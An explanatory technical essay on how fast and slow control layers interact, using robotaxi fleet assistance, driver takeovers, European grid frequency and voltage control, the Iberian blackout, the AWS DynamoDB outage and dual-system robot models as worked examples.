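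The company stopped its service in the area while the power was still out. It directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. This reduced the number of new requests and moved waiting cars out of traffic. Taking these steps before the backlog formed would have helped more, so a fleet needs a trigger for them that does not depend on overloaded staff. The trigger could be the length of the queue. For example, a controller could direct cars to park whenever the expected wait exceeds two minutes.

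Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The number of requests grows with the number of cars, so a rule that suits a small fleet can overwhelm the staff of a large one. Waymo said it was refining the rule to match its current scale.

The company's main change is a software update that gives every car information about regional power cuts, so it can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Smart Cities Dive reported on 5 January 2026 that the company was rolling out the update. The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its coordination with the city.

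In the 1,000-vehicle example, the same kind of change would help more than hiring more operators. If information about the outage let nine vehicles in ten proceed without help, only 100 requests would arrive in five minutes, or 20 a minute, which is exactly what 40 operators can handle. The upper layer would resolve the shared problem once and send the solution to the whole fleet, instead of resolving it separately for each vehicle.

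The update addresses a past event. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could bring down the mobile network as well as the traffic lights. The cars would then need to get off the road safely without hearing from an operator.

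### Missed events and false alarms

A company can reduce its operators' workload by making its vehicles request help less often, but some vehicles will then go ahead when they should have waited. How bad this trade-off is depends on how well the software detects its own mistakes.

Suppose each of the 1,000 vehicles meets 20 doubtful situations an hour, and its choice would be wrong in 1% of them. Without help, the fleet would make 200 wrong choices and 19,800 right ones an hour. The software gives each situation a doubt score and requests help if the score exceeds a threshold. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 when the vehicle's choice is right and 2 when it is wrong.

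| Threshold | Wrong choices caught | Requests per hour | Unnecessary requests | Operators busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 3,310 | 95% | 110 |
| 1.7 | 62% | 1,006 | 88% | 34 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 185 | 67% | 6 |

The middle row gives almost the same workload as the earlier example. At this threshold, operators miss 76 wrong choices an hour because the vehicles don't send a request. Yet seven out of eight requests that operators do receive are unnecessary, because right choices are much more common than wrong ones.

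Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better sensors or software can reduce both by moving the two curves further apart. If the wrong choices were centred on 3 instead of 2, the threshold of 1.7 would catch 90% of them with only about 6% more requests.

A power cut could instead increase requests to operators. If dark traffic signals raised every doubt score by 1.7, half of the harmless situations would exceed the threshold. The fleet would then send about 10,000 requests an hour, ten times the usual number, with the threshold unchanged. With information about the outage, the software could subtract the extra doubt caused by the dark signals. Raising the threshold for everything would also reduce requests, but it would hide other problems, such as a pedestrian in the junction.

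Operators' judgement may get worse as false alarms accumulate, but the table treats it as constant. The Safety Centre warns that operators who receive too many alarms during stable operation stop believing them and get into the habit of ignoring them. An operator who sees seven unnecessary requests for every useful one may start approving requests without checking them. A lower threshold could then catch fewer mistakes, just as false recoveries might lead pilots to switch off a ground-collision system.

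The right threshold also depends on what a vehicle does while it waits for an operator. An unnecessary request wastes a few minutes if the vehicle can wait safely in a parking bay, but it may cause an accident or delay an ambulance if the vehicle has to stop in a junction. Making it safer to wait therefore lets designers choose a lower threshold, provided they have enough operators.

### Handing a car back to its driver

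A driver who supervises a single car has no queue of requests to handle, but may be reading or watching a film when the car requests a takeover. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let drivers turn their attention away from the road under certain conditions. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

After issuing a takeover request, the system must keep driving until the driver takes over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, which the regulation calls a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It normally has to wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, but it may start at once after a severe failure.

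*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took a mean of about 2.7 seconds to take over from the automation. They responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or another device.

Average takeover times are again a poor basis for design. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control without time pressure. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and drivers took longer when they had been doing another task. Some of the slow responses were probably deliberate, since nothing forced the drivers to hurry. Even so, a system that relied on every driver responding within ten seconds would sometimes have nobody in control.

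Takeover time can also understate the problem, because many experiments measure it only until the driver first steers, brakes or switches the automation off. A driver can take the wheel within two seconds and still not know what is in the next lane.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 m in those ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the usual maximum in a minimum-risk manoeuvre, it needs about another 160 m to stop. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires a request early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, the request must come at least 520 m before that point.

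A car's sensors may not detect an unexpected obstacle until it is 200 m away. At about 130 km/h, the car reaches it in 5.5 seconds. Some drivers would not have looked up by then, so the automated system has to brake or steer by itself. The driver can take over afterwards.

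## How the separation is lost: power grids and cloud services

Designers can plan around the known slowness of drivers and operators, but a layer whose speed changes after the system enters service is harder to plan for. Power grids and cloud services both rely on layers with well-separated response times, and in 2025 each suffered a major outage in which corrections came too late.

### Frequency control after the loss of a power station

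The grid of continental Europe runs at 50 Hz. When consumption exceeds generation, the missing energy comes out of the rotating generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Suppose the grid suddenly loses 3,000 MW of generation, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. European rules require the primary reserve to cover a loss of this size, and three layers of control respond to it.

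| Layer | Who acts | Measurement | Full response within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Controllers at power stations and batteries | Local frequency | 30 seconds |
| Secondary | The grid operator's central controller | Frequency and cross-border flows | 5 minutes |
| Tertiary | Grid operators, often through a shared market platform | Remaining shortage of power | 12.5 minutes |

Under primary control, each participating power station adds power in proportion to the drop in frequency and must deliver half of the required amount within 15 seconds. The stations use their whole reserve when the frequency is 0.2 Hz below normal, so after this loss the grid settles at about 49.8 Hz. The heated tank's proportional controller left the same kind of offset.

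Secondary control removes the offset with integral action. Each operator's central controller calculates an area control error:

ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + KΔf

Here Δf is the frequency deviation and K is the area's primary response in megawatts per hertz. Suppose the loss occurs in an area that provides a tenth of the primary response, so its K is 1,500 MW per hertz. Its own stations add 300 MW and its neighbours send the other 2,700 MW. The area control error is −2,700 − 300 = −3,000 MW, which is exactly the lost generation.

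A neighbour with the same K exports 300 MW more than scheduled, but its KΔf is −300 MW, so its error is zero. Only the area that lost the generation adds secondary power, although the frequency has fallen in both. Tertiary control then brings in other generators to free the secondary reserve for the next disturbance.

Secondary control has ten times as long to respond as primary control, so the primary response has largely settled before the central controller has moved far. Tertiary control has only 2.5 times as long as secondary control, but it needs less separation because it sends occasional instructions instead of continuously correcting the frequency. These ratios compare deadlines for full activation, not closed-loop time constants.

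### What happens with less rotating mass

Until the primary reserve arrives, the energy stored in rotating machines is the main brake on the fall in frequency. If E is that energy, ΔP the missing power and f₀ the normal frequency of 50 Hz, the frequency initially falls at a rate of

f₀ΔP/(2E)

In a grid with 1,500 gigajoules of stored energy, losing 3,000 MW of generation makes the frequency fall by 0.05 Hz per second. Halving the stored energy doubles the rate.

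Solar panels, batteries and most new wind turbines connect to the grid through power converters, which use electronic switches to produce alternating current. A heavy generator releases extra energy when the frequency falls, but a converter does so only if engineers program it to. As converters replace conventional power stations, E shrinks.

This also reduces the separation between the frequency and the power stations that correct it. The two behave like the simple cascade, with the frequency in place of the level and the stations' output in place of the flow. If the output responded instantly, the frequency would settle with a time constant of 2E/(f₀K), where K is now 15,000 MW per hertz for the whole grid. For E = 1,500 gigajoules, that is 4 seconds. The table shows what happens if the output has its own time constant, ignoring the small fall in consumption that a lower frequency causes.

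| Stored energy | Time constant of output | Separation ratio | Lowest frequency | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 GJ | 4 s | 1 | 49.74 Hz | 10 s |
| 750 GJ | 4 s | 0.5 | 49.66 Hz | 6 s |
| 375 GJ | 4 s | 0.25 | 49.55 Hz | 4 s |
| 375 GJ | 0.5 s | 2 | 49.79 Hz | 2 s |

In the last row, batteries instead of turbines provide the primary response. They act so quickly that the frequency barely drops below the 49.8 Hz at which it settles. Converters therefore reduce the separation when they replace rotating mass but can restore it when they supply the reserve.

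All four cases stay well above 49 Hz, where European grids start to disconnect customers automatically. The danger is greater for a region that breaks away from the rest of the grid. If a region with 60 gigajoules is short of 2,500 MW when it separates, its frequency falls by about 1 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in about one second, before most turbines have responded.

### Converters that act as fast as the lines

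Faster converters can face a different limit, which is the time the current in a power line takes to settle after the voltage at one end changes. The time constant is the line's inductance divided by its resistance. For a typical high-voltage line, whose reactance is ten times its resistance, it is about 0.03 seconds.

Older grid models leave out the time a power line takes to respond. A large generator takes about a second to change its angle relative to the others, some 30 times longer than the line takes to respond, so a model can treat the line as settled. A converter that adjusts its voltage within 0.03 seconds acts at least as fast as the line, which removes the separation. Subotić and colleagues developed their stability test for stacks of many layers with grids like this in mind. They warn that models without line dynamics break down when fast converters dominate.

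In Subotić and colleagues' solution, the power lines respond faster than one part of the converter's control system and slower than the other. The slow part decides what voltage the converter should produce, and fast inner loops control the voltage and current. The slow part has to give the lines time to settle, so it can't use the converter's full speed. They calculated limits on the control gains, setpoints and power flows that guarantee stability, and tested the design in a detailed simulation.

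### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published its final report in March 2026. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (ENTSO-E, 2026) calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and attributes it to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control.

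Voltage differs from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, which is measured in megavars and flows back and forth between electric and magnetic fields without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A long, lightly loaded line supplies more reactive power than it absorbs.

The table combines times from the panel's press briefing (ENTSO-E, *Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026) and a trade-press account (Power Magazine, *Anatomy of a Blackout*).

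| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | The grid oscillates at 0.63 Hz because of converters in southern Spain |
| 12:19–12:22 | Distant parts of the European grid swing against each other at 0.2 Hz |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces disconnect another 928 MW |
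| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses |

The operators brought both oscillations under control by switching on more lines and reducing exports to France. These measures also raised the voltage, because more lines were supplying reactive power and each carried less load. The operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was too low during the oscillations. Minutes later the voltage was rising and they needed those reactors again.

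In the first 48 seconds after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. They were running at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed was a fixed fraction of their output. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that this fraction is 0.203 at a power factor of 0.98, so the grid lost about 100 megavars of absorption as the voltage was rising.

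The Granada plants had been absorbing another 165 megavars when they disconnected. Losing that absorption raised the voltage at other plants, whose overvoltage protection then disconnected them too, and each disconnection removed more absorption. The first step of this cascade took 19 seconds and the next took about one second.

A control room that monitored only the 400 kV grid had little warning. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the grid voltage was 417.9 kV, below even Portugal's 420 kV limit. Protection inside a plant can respond to the voltage on the plant's side of the transformer, which may be higher in relative terms. Albustami and Taha note that the final report documents several disconnections of this kind.

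### Voltage controls that were too slow

Some voltage controls act automatically within a second, while others need an operator to act. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a slide presentation on the panel's earlier factual report, separates the two groups, and the final report explains why each failed to stop the voltage rise.

| Control | Operation | In the final minute |
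|---|---|---|
| Conventional generators | Automatic | Absorbed less reactive power than the grid needed |
| Renewable plants | Automatic | Followed their own output instead of the voltage |
| Static compensators and direct-current converters | Automatic | Fast enough, but the grid had too little fast control in total |
| Shunt reactors | Manual | Too slow |
| Switching lines and changing transformer taps | Manual | Too slow |

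According to ENTSO-E's briefing, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. The operators could not connect the rest in time. An operator who noticed the voltage rise at once would have had less than a minute before the first large disconnection, whereas process plants allow ten minutes for an operator to deal with an alarm. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only generators, static compensators and direct-current links could have limited the voltage.

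The fast layer was therefore too weak, and the slow layer couldn't compensate. Most of the causes lay in rules and settings. Converters can adjust reactive power quickly, but Spanish rules required renewable plants to use a fixed power factor. The rules did not specify how quickly conventional generators had to respond to voltage changes, and several absorbed less reactive power than they were supposed to. pv magazine adds that the operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power required and the amount supplied.

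The voltage margins were also small. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Power Magazine reports that some plants had set their protection to trip below the required level and that some disconnected with no delay to let a brief spike pass. A fast voltage rise was then enough to set off the cascade, even if the operators could have corrected the same rise spread over ten minutes.

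Europe's system for classifying grid incidents is also suited to slower events. It counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. According to a reposted section of the final report, *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds, so it did not count as a violation.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed and was fast enough for the problem it was built for, a shortage of generation. Here the voltage was out of control, but load shedding responded to frequency, which fell only after the voltage cascade was under way. Disconnecting customers can also raise the voltage, because it reduces the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power.

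The panel's simulations contradict some early commentary that blamed a lack of inertia from rotating mass. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the UK Energy Research Centre, quotes the final report's finding that the system would have lost synchronism even with significantly more inertia. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, had already argued that inertia was not the cause and that reactors could not replace the dynamic control that generators were required to provide. The operator had an interest in blaming the generators, and pv magazine reports that the panel spread responsibility among the operator, the generators and the regulatory framework.

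The panel recommends that renewable plants control voltage directly wherever possible and that operators automate the shunt reactors. Albustami and Taha propose a test that operators could run beforehand to calculate, for each possible event, whether any plant's protection would act before the available controls could lower the voltage. In simulations of five test grids, the method flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the time the protection took to act. No grid operator has yet confirmed those results in service, and the method needs protection settings that operators often don't have.

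### Dynamo, a hierarchy with deliberate gaps

A data centre has its own small power grid. Facebook connects more servers to its circuits than they could supply at full power, to avoid paying for capacity that the servers seldom use. For example, a main switchboard rated at 2.5 MW can feed four smaller boards rated at 1.25 MW each. If too many servers are busy at once, a circuit breaker may cut the power to all of them.

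*Dynamo* (Wu, Deng and colleagues) describes the system that prevents this. A small program on each server reports the server's power use and can limit it. Each leaf controller supervises several hundred servers and reads power every 3 seconds. Upper controllers supervise the leaf controllers and read power every 9 seconds.

Both intervals depend on how long the layer below takes to settle. A server's power takes about two seconds to stabilise after a new limit, so a leaf controller that read it every second would often measure a value that was still changing. Wu and colleagues set the upper controllers' interval to 9 seconds because it had to exceed the leaf controllers' settling time. In one example, a leaf controller brought the power draw of several hundred web servers down to a safe level in about 6 seconds.

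The ratio of 3 therefore compares update rates. In this example, the upper controller's interval was only 1.5 times the leaf controller's settling time. If settling had taken 12 seconds, the upper controller would have read the power before it settled.

The upper controller reduces the harm from such an early reading by sending power limits rather than instructions to cut power by a given amount. Suppose a circuit with a limit of 300 kW feeds two groups of servers that use 190 and 130 kW, when each should use at most 150. Their total is 20 kW too high, so the upper controller limits the first group to 170 kW. If that group has fallen only to 180 kW by the next reading, the total is still 10 kW too high, and the new limit is again 170 kW. Instructions to cut 20 kW and then another 10 kW would have pushed the group down to 160 kW, which is 10 kW lower than necessary.

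Each leaf controller applies the lower of two limits, the one from the controller above it and the one for its own circuit breaker, like the minimum selector on the heated tank's valve. It also uses hysteresis to avoid repeatedly imposing and lifting the cap. It typically starts capping power at 99% of the breaker's rating, aims for 95%, and lifts the cap only when power falls below a threshold lower than both.

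The whole process must finish before a breaker trips. Breakers withstand small overloads for longer than large ones, and those at higher levels trip sooner at the same overload. A breaker for a row of racks withstands a 40% overload for about a minute, while a main switchboard withstands only 15% for the same time. Power also varies less at higher levels, because peaks in different rows partly cancel out. An overload of about 5% can trip a main switchboard in two minutes, which leaves an upper controller time for about 13 readings.

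Wu and colleagues report that Dynamo prevented 18 potential outages in six months. They can't know that every breaker would have tripped, but in one case servers restarting after an earlier failure pushed a switchboard to 1.3 times its normal daily peak, close to the breaker's limit. The upper controller kept the power below that limit by capping three rows.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

DynamoDB, a database service from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), became unreachable in the northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a planner and its executors.

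Programs reach DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the addresses of working machines. A program called the DNS Planner periodically decides which machines should receive traffic and in what proportions. Any of three independent programs called DNS Enactors can apply its plans. Each Enactor runs in a different group of data centres, so that the service can survive the loss of one.

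Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one applied previously. It then worked through a list of service addresses, called endpoints, and updated them one by one. This normally finished quickly, so the check was still valid at the end. On 19 October, events took a different course:

1. One Enactor started to apply a plan but met unusually long delays and had to retry several endpoints.
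2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newest and applied it to every endpoint.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
5. The second Enactor started its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, because it was many generations out of date.

The deletion removed every address for the regional endpoint. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented all three Enactors from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. DynamoDB failed at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS records as the source 50 minutes later and restored them by 2:25 a.m.

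In this design, the Enactor is the fast layer and the Planner is the slow one. A delay reversed their speeds for one Enactor, which took longer to apply a single plan than the Planner took to produce many. Having three Enactors protected the service against the failure of one, but it also made it possible for an old plan to overwrite a newer one. A single Enactor would have applied the old plan late, but could not have replaced a newer plan with it.

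The delayed plan was out of date, like a robot's plan based on an old observation, but its age alone did not cause the outage. The Enactor checked the plan before the delay but not again when it wrote to the endpoint. If each new plan had a higher number than the last, a rule rejecting any plan numbered lower than the current one, applied in the same step as each write, would have stopped the old plan. A second rule against deleting a plan still in use would have preserved the addresses even after the old plan overwrote the new one.

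AWS used transactions that prevented two Enactors from changing an endpoint at the same time. These kept each update complete but did not ensure that updates took effect in the right order. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before restarting them.

### Timing failures during the recovery

Restoring DynamoDB exposed other timing assumptions in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management program keeps a lease on each physical machine and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. During the outage these leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones.

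When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew all the expired leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each failure put another attempt in the queue. Suppose a manager can renew 100 leases a second and an attempt times out after five minutes. It can renew 30,000 leases in time, but if 100,000 expire together, most attempts time out while they wait, and the retries take up capacity that the others need.

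AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers reduced the incoming work and began selectively restarting the managers, which cleared their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

New servers could then start, but the system that gives them their network settings had its own backlog. Another layer, which checks whether servers are healthy, began testing them before their settings had arrived. Healthy servers alternately failed and passed these checks, so the system repeatedly removed them from service and put them back. This added to the load on the checking system and delayed its results, which triggered automatic removal of capacity from whole groups of data centres.

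This is chatter, as when a safety monitor returns control too readily. Hysteresis alone would have been a poor remedy, because a failed health check could not be interpreted without first checking whether the network settings had arrived. Engineers stopped the automatic removals at 9:36 a.m. and returned the available capacity to service. AWS says it will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in such a case and will slow incoming work when the queue for network settings grows.

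### Changes in speed that break a working design

A cascade works better with a fast inner loop, but when there are more than two layers, speeding up a middle layer also brings it closer in speed to the layer below. A faster converter is further from the slow frequency controls above it but closer to the lines through which it acts. Engineers who speed up one layer therefore need to check the separation on both sides.

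An executor that is slow only occasionally is harder to detect. Suppose a planner issues a plan every minute and three executors each apply it, usually within a second, so the typical separation is a factor of 60. Together the executors make about 1.6 million updates a year. If one update in a million takes long enough for a newer plan to overtake it, this happens once or twice a year. Such rare delays barely change the average time, so engineers have to measure the slowest updates, including those made under heavy load or during recovery from another failure.

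Some delays will remain, so the executor also needs a way to recognise a plan that is no longer valid. A version number identifies a plan that a newer one has replaced, but it doesn't show whether the planner has stopped. An expiry time covers that case, provided the executor has a safe action to take when the time runs out. A mobile robot can often stop, but a cloud service should usually keep its last working addresses, because deleting them would cause the outage that the expiry time was meant to prevent.

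## Robots with a slow reasoning model and a fast action model

In some recent robots, the slow planner and the fast executor are both neural networks. The planner is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. It can identify the popcorn scoop on a crowded counter, but each answer takes from a tenth of a second to several seconds. The executor is a smaller network that typically turns camera images into movements 20 to 30 times a second. Researchers call a network that turns images and an instruction into actions a vision-language-action model (VLA), and one with a slow part and a fast part a dual-system VLA.

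The balancing robot's engineers could calculate a tracking bound because they had equations for both layers. Nobody has such equations for these networks, so the evidence comes mostly from trials.

### From an instruction to a motor command

Zou, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation*, describe a system called DuoCore-FS, which they tested on a two-armed robot in a popcorn kiosk. It works in five steps:

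1. Three cameras photograph the scene, and sensors measure the positions of the arms and torso.
2. The slow model, with about 3 billion parameters, processes the images, the measurements and the instruction one to three times a second. It produces a coarse description of the next movements and a set of internal vectors, which are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning in words.
3. It writes the vectors to a buffer.
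4. The fast model takes the latest vectors from the buffer 25 to 30 times a second, along with fresh images and measurements.
5. The fast model starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into the next 32 actions for the whole body.

If the slow model is late, the fast model keeps using the old vectors. The fast model also receives the original instruction, because the vectors alone might leave out details of the task.

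Training adjusts the vectors until the fast model's actions match human demonstrations, so no engineer decides what the vectors should contain. Zou and colleagues collected about ten hours of these demonstrations. They also trained the fast model to work with old vectors by giving it images up to 25 frames newer than those the slow model processed.

They estimate that the delay is at most about two of the slow model's update periods, one to calculate the vectors and one until the next set arrives. This is the plan-age bound for a planner whose latency equals its update period. The delay can reach 0.67 seconds at three updates a second and two seconds at one update a second. If the cameras deliver 30 frames a second, the 25 frames used in training last 0.83 seconds, which covers the delay at the faster update rate but not at the slower one.

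### What the slow model sends

The slow model commonly passes internal vectors to the fast one. According to Zou and colleagues, Figure's Helix, a system for humanoid robots, also sends only vectors to its fast model. *UniFS* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's GR00T N1 in much the same way. But people can't read these vectors, so after a failure it is hard to tell which model made the mistake.

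*ABot-N1* (2026), a navigation system, uses a point in the camera image instead. Its 4-billion-parameter slow model marks the next safe spot on the robot's route, about 3 m ahead indoors and 5 m ahead outdoors. For most tasks, it also marks the destination once that comes into view. When the robot is following a spoken route or searching for an object, the slow model also writes a short explanation.

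The fast model, with 2 billion parameters, then plans the next five waypoints. It receives both the old and new images because the robot has moved since the slow model marked the point. After a failure, an engineer can tell from the marked point whether the slow model chose a bad spot or the fast model failed to reach a good one.

The point marked by the slow model also makes the fast model easier to train. Suppose a tree blocks the way, and the demonstrations pass it equally often on the left and on the right. A network trained to minimise its average error may average the two paths and steer into the tree. If the slow model has already marked a point to the left of the tree, only the left path is sensible.

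A third option is to send the fast model a prediction. In Joy Future Academy's *ZimaBlue* (2026), a slow model with 5 billion parameters learns to predict how the camera's video will continue. A fast model a tenth of that size uses the features computed for this prediction to produce new actions 30 times a second on a single graphics card. The developers cut the time per update from 450 to 33 milliseconds, but part of the gain came from using fewer refinement passes and running the calculations more efficiently.

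### When the slow model runs

In a synchronous design, the fast model waits for the slow one before every new set of actions. The wait grows with the size of the slow model. Zou and colleagues measured 12.5 updates a second for π0, a widely used VLA with this design. *RoboDuo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in which the large model generates the motor commands. Every command has to wait for that model, including the many that a small network could have produced.

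Other designs run the slow model once every fixed number of fast-model steps. In *LaST0* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), that number is two, four or eight. This reduces the average time per step, but if the two models take turns, the fast one still has to wait at regular intervals. Suppose the slow model takes 300 milliseconds and the fast one 30. If the slow model runs every fourth step, three steps take 30 milliseconds each and the fourth takes 330. The average is 105 milliseconds, but once every four steps the robot goes a third of a second without new actions.

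In an asynchronous design such as DuoCore-FS or ABot-N1, the two models run in parallel, each at its own pace. When the slow model takes longer to answer, the fast model keeps acting on older guidance, so the robot does not have to wait. Because the age of the guidance varies, Zou and colleagues train with random delays.

Published labels do not always reliably identify a system's design. Zou and colleagues describe the earlier system HiRT as synchronous, while Sun and colleagues describe it as asynchronous.

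Wang and colleagues use slow reasoning only at the start of a task and after an attempt. At the start, a language model writes a short program that runs an ordinary VLA on the whole task, then has a model judge from a new image whether the task is complete. If it is not, control passes permanently to a second VLA, trained on short skills such as grasping and placing, which works through a list of steps. The program checks each step and allows up to three tries.

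This is a form of event triggering, but the program checks for the event only when an attempt ends. If a bowl slips out of the gripper two seconds into an attempt, the first VLA may spend the rest of the attempt moving an empty gripper.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In 500 trials per system on the suite with the longest tasks, it raised the success rate of one VLA from 87.4% to 91.6% and another from 93.6% to 96.2%. This removed a third of the first VLA's failures and about two-fifths of the second's. When the VLAs had trained on more data and failed less often, the gains were below one percentage point. On a real robot that arranged fruit, the success rate rose from 36.7% to 53.3%.

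The improvement cannot be attributed to the completion check alone, because the robot also gets extra attempts and a second VLA. The check can be wrong in two ways, like the vehicles' doubt scores in the fleet example. It can mistake a failure for a success, which leaves the task unfinished, or a success for a failure, in which case the second VLA may disturb finished work.

### Action chunks and how to join them

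The 32 actions that DuoCore-FS produces at once are called an action chunk. Most recent VLAs use chunks because the robot can carry out one while the network calculates the next. At 30 actions a second, the chunk lasts about a second. A robot that carried out the whole chunk could not react to anything that happened during that second, so it normally switches to a newer chunk early, and successive chunks overlap.

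Switching to a new chunk can cause a jolt. Suppose a robot carries out 20 actions a second and takes 100 milliseconds to calculate a new chunk. By the time the chunk is ready, it is too late for the first two actions, so the robot skips them and starts with the third. Meanwhile the arm has followed the old chunk for two more steps, and the new chunk's third action may call for a different position.

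*NebulaVLA* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) solves this by fixing the start of the new chunk. Its network also refines random numbers into actions. After each refinement pass, the program overwrites the first few actions with the ones the robot is about to carry out from the old chunk, so the rest of the new chunk has to continue smoothly from them. Image generators use the same method to extend a picture beyond its edges. During training, the number of fixed actions varies from zero to three, so the network learns to handle different delays.

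In ten trials on a real robot, the method reduced jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by between 13% and 45% in the seven joints of one arm, with an average reduction of 26%. However, the robot reacts more slowly because it cannot change the fixed actions when something new happens. At 20 actions a second, three of them last 150 milliseconds, so an emergency stop needs a separate path to the motors.

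Chunks also make published speeds harder to compare. Sun and colleagues report a throughput of 449 Hz, which counts individual actions. Their system takes 17.8 milliseconds on average to produce a chunk of eight actions, so the network processes new images only about 56 times a second.

### How much delay a sidewalk robot can tolerate

Peng, He and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of delay most directly in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*. Their delivery robot has a fast planner that proposes and scores 64 paths five times a second, each covering the next four seconds. The path with the highest score is often not the best one. In about 2,000 difficult scenes, such as junctions and encounters with pedestrians, the top-scoring path was on average 1.64 m from the path a human operator had driven, while the closest of the 64 was 0.39 m away.

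When a vision-language model chose among the 18 highest-scoring paths, the average error fell to 1.16 m. But on about 3,000 routine scenes, the model did worse than the planner. A robot should therefore consider the model's choice but not always follow it.

The most accurate model took a median of 8.1 seconds to answer, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which is designed for robots, took 14.4 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite took only 1.7 seconds and had an average error of 1.21 m, so Peng and colleagues used it on their robot.

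By the time the answer arrives, the robot has moved and the planner has proposed new paths. The program works out where the chosen path now lies relative to the robot and drops the part that the robot has already passed. It then compares the rest with each new path and adjusts the planner's scores:

new score = planner's score + λ e^(−age/τ) × similarity

Here λ sets how much influence the model has, and τ sets how quickly that influence fades. On the robot τ is 5 seconds, so a choice keeps 58% of its original weight after 2.7 seconds, the median delay in one test run. The robot always follows the current path with the highest new score, rather than the old path itself, and that score accounts for obstacles the planner has detected since the model's choice.

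Peng and colleagues first compared this method, score fusion, with simpler ones in a simulation of up to 100 short drives. They made the planner's scores unreliable and replaced the vision-language model with a program that always picked the best path but answered up to five seconds late. When the robot followed the delayed path directly and sent each request only after receiving the previous answer, its success rate collapsed at delays above two seconds and was close to zero at four. When it instead sent a new request every second, the rate collapsed at about three seconds. Score fusion still succeeded in more than 80% of drives at a delay of five seconds.

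The plan-age bound can explain both collapses. With a delay of two seconds and one request at a time, the robot may have to follow a path until the path is 2 + 2 = 4 seconds old, the full time each path covers. With a request every second, a path reaches that age when the delay is three seconds.

The result for a five-second delay is less impressive than it looks because the simulation had no cameras or moving people, and the stand-in for the model never made a mistake. An old choice could become outdated only because the robot had moved. Peng and colleagues found that the robot did slightly better in simulation if old choices kept their full weight. They still let the weight of old choices fade because a real answer can become wrong as the scene changes.

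They then tested the system on five real routes, with answers arriving over a mobile network after 1.5 to 3 seconds. A person walked with the robot and took over whenever it was about to leave the sidewalk or hit something.

| What the robot followed | Takeovers per 100 m | Takeovers per minute |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's favourite path | 3.49 | 0.99 |
| The model's old path, one request at a time | 8.15 | 1.19 |
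| The model's old path, a request every second | 4.40 | 1.15 |
| The current path closest to the old one, one request at a time | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| The current path closest to the old one, a request every second | 2.18 | 0.59 |
| Score fusion | 1.31 | 0.37 |
| Probability fusion | 0.87 | 0.24 |

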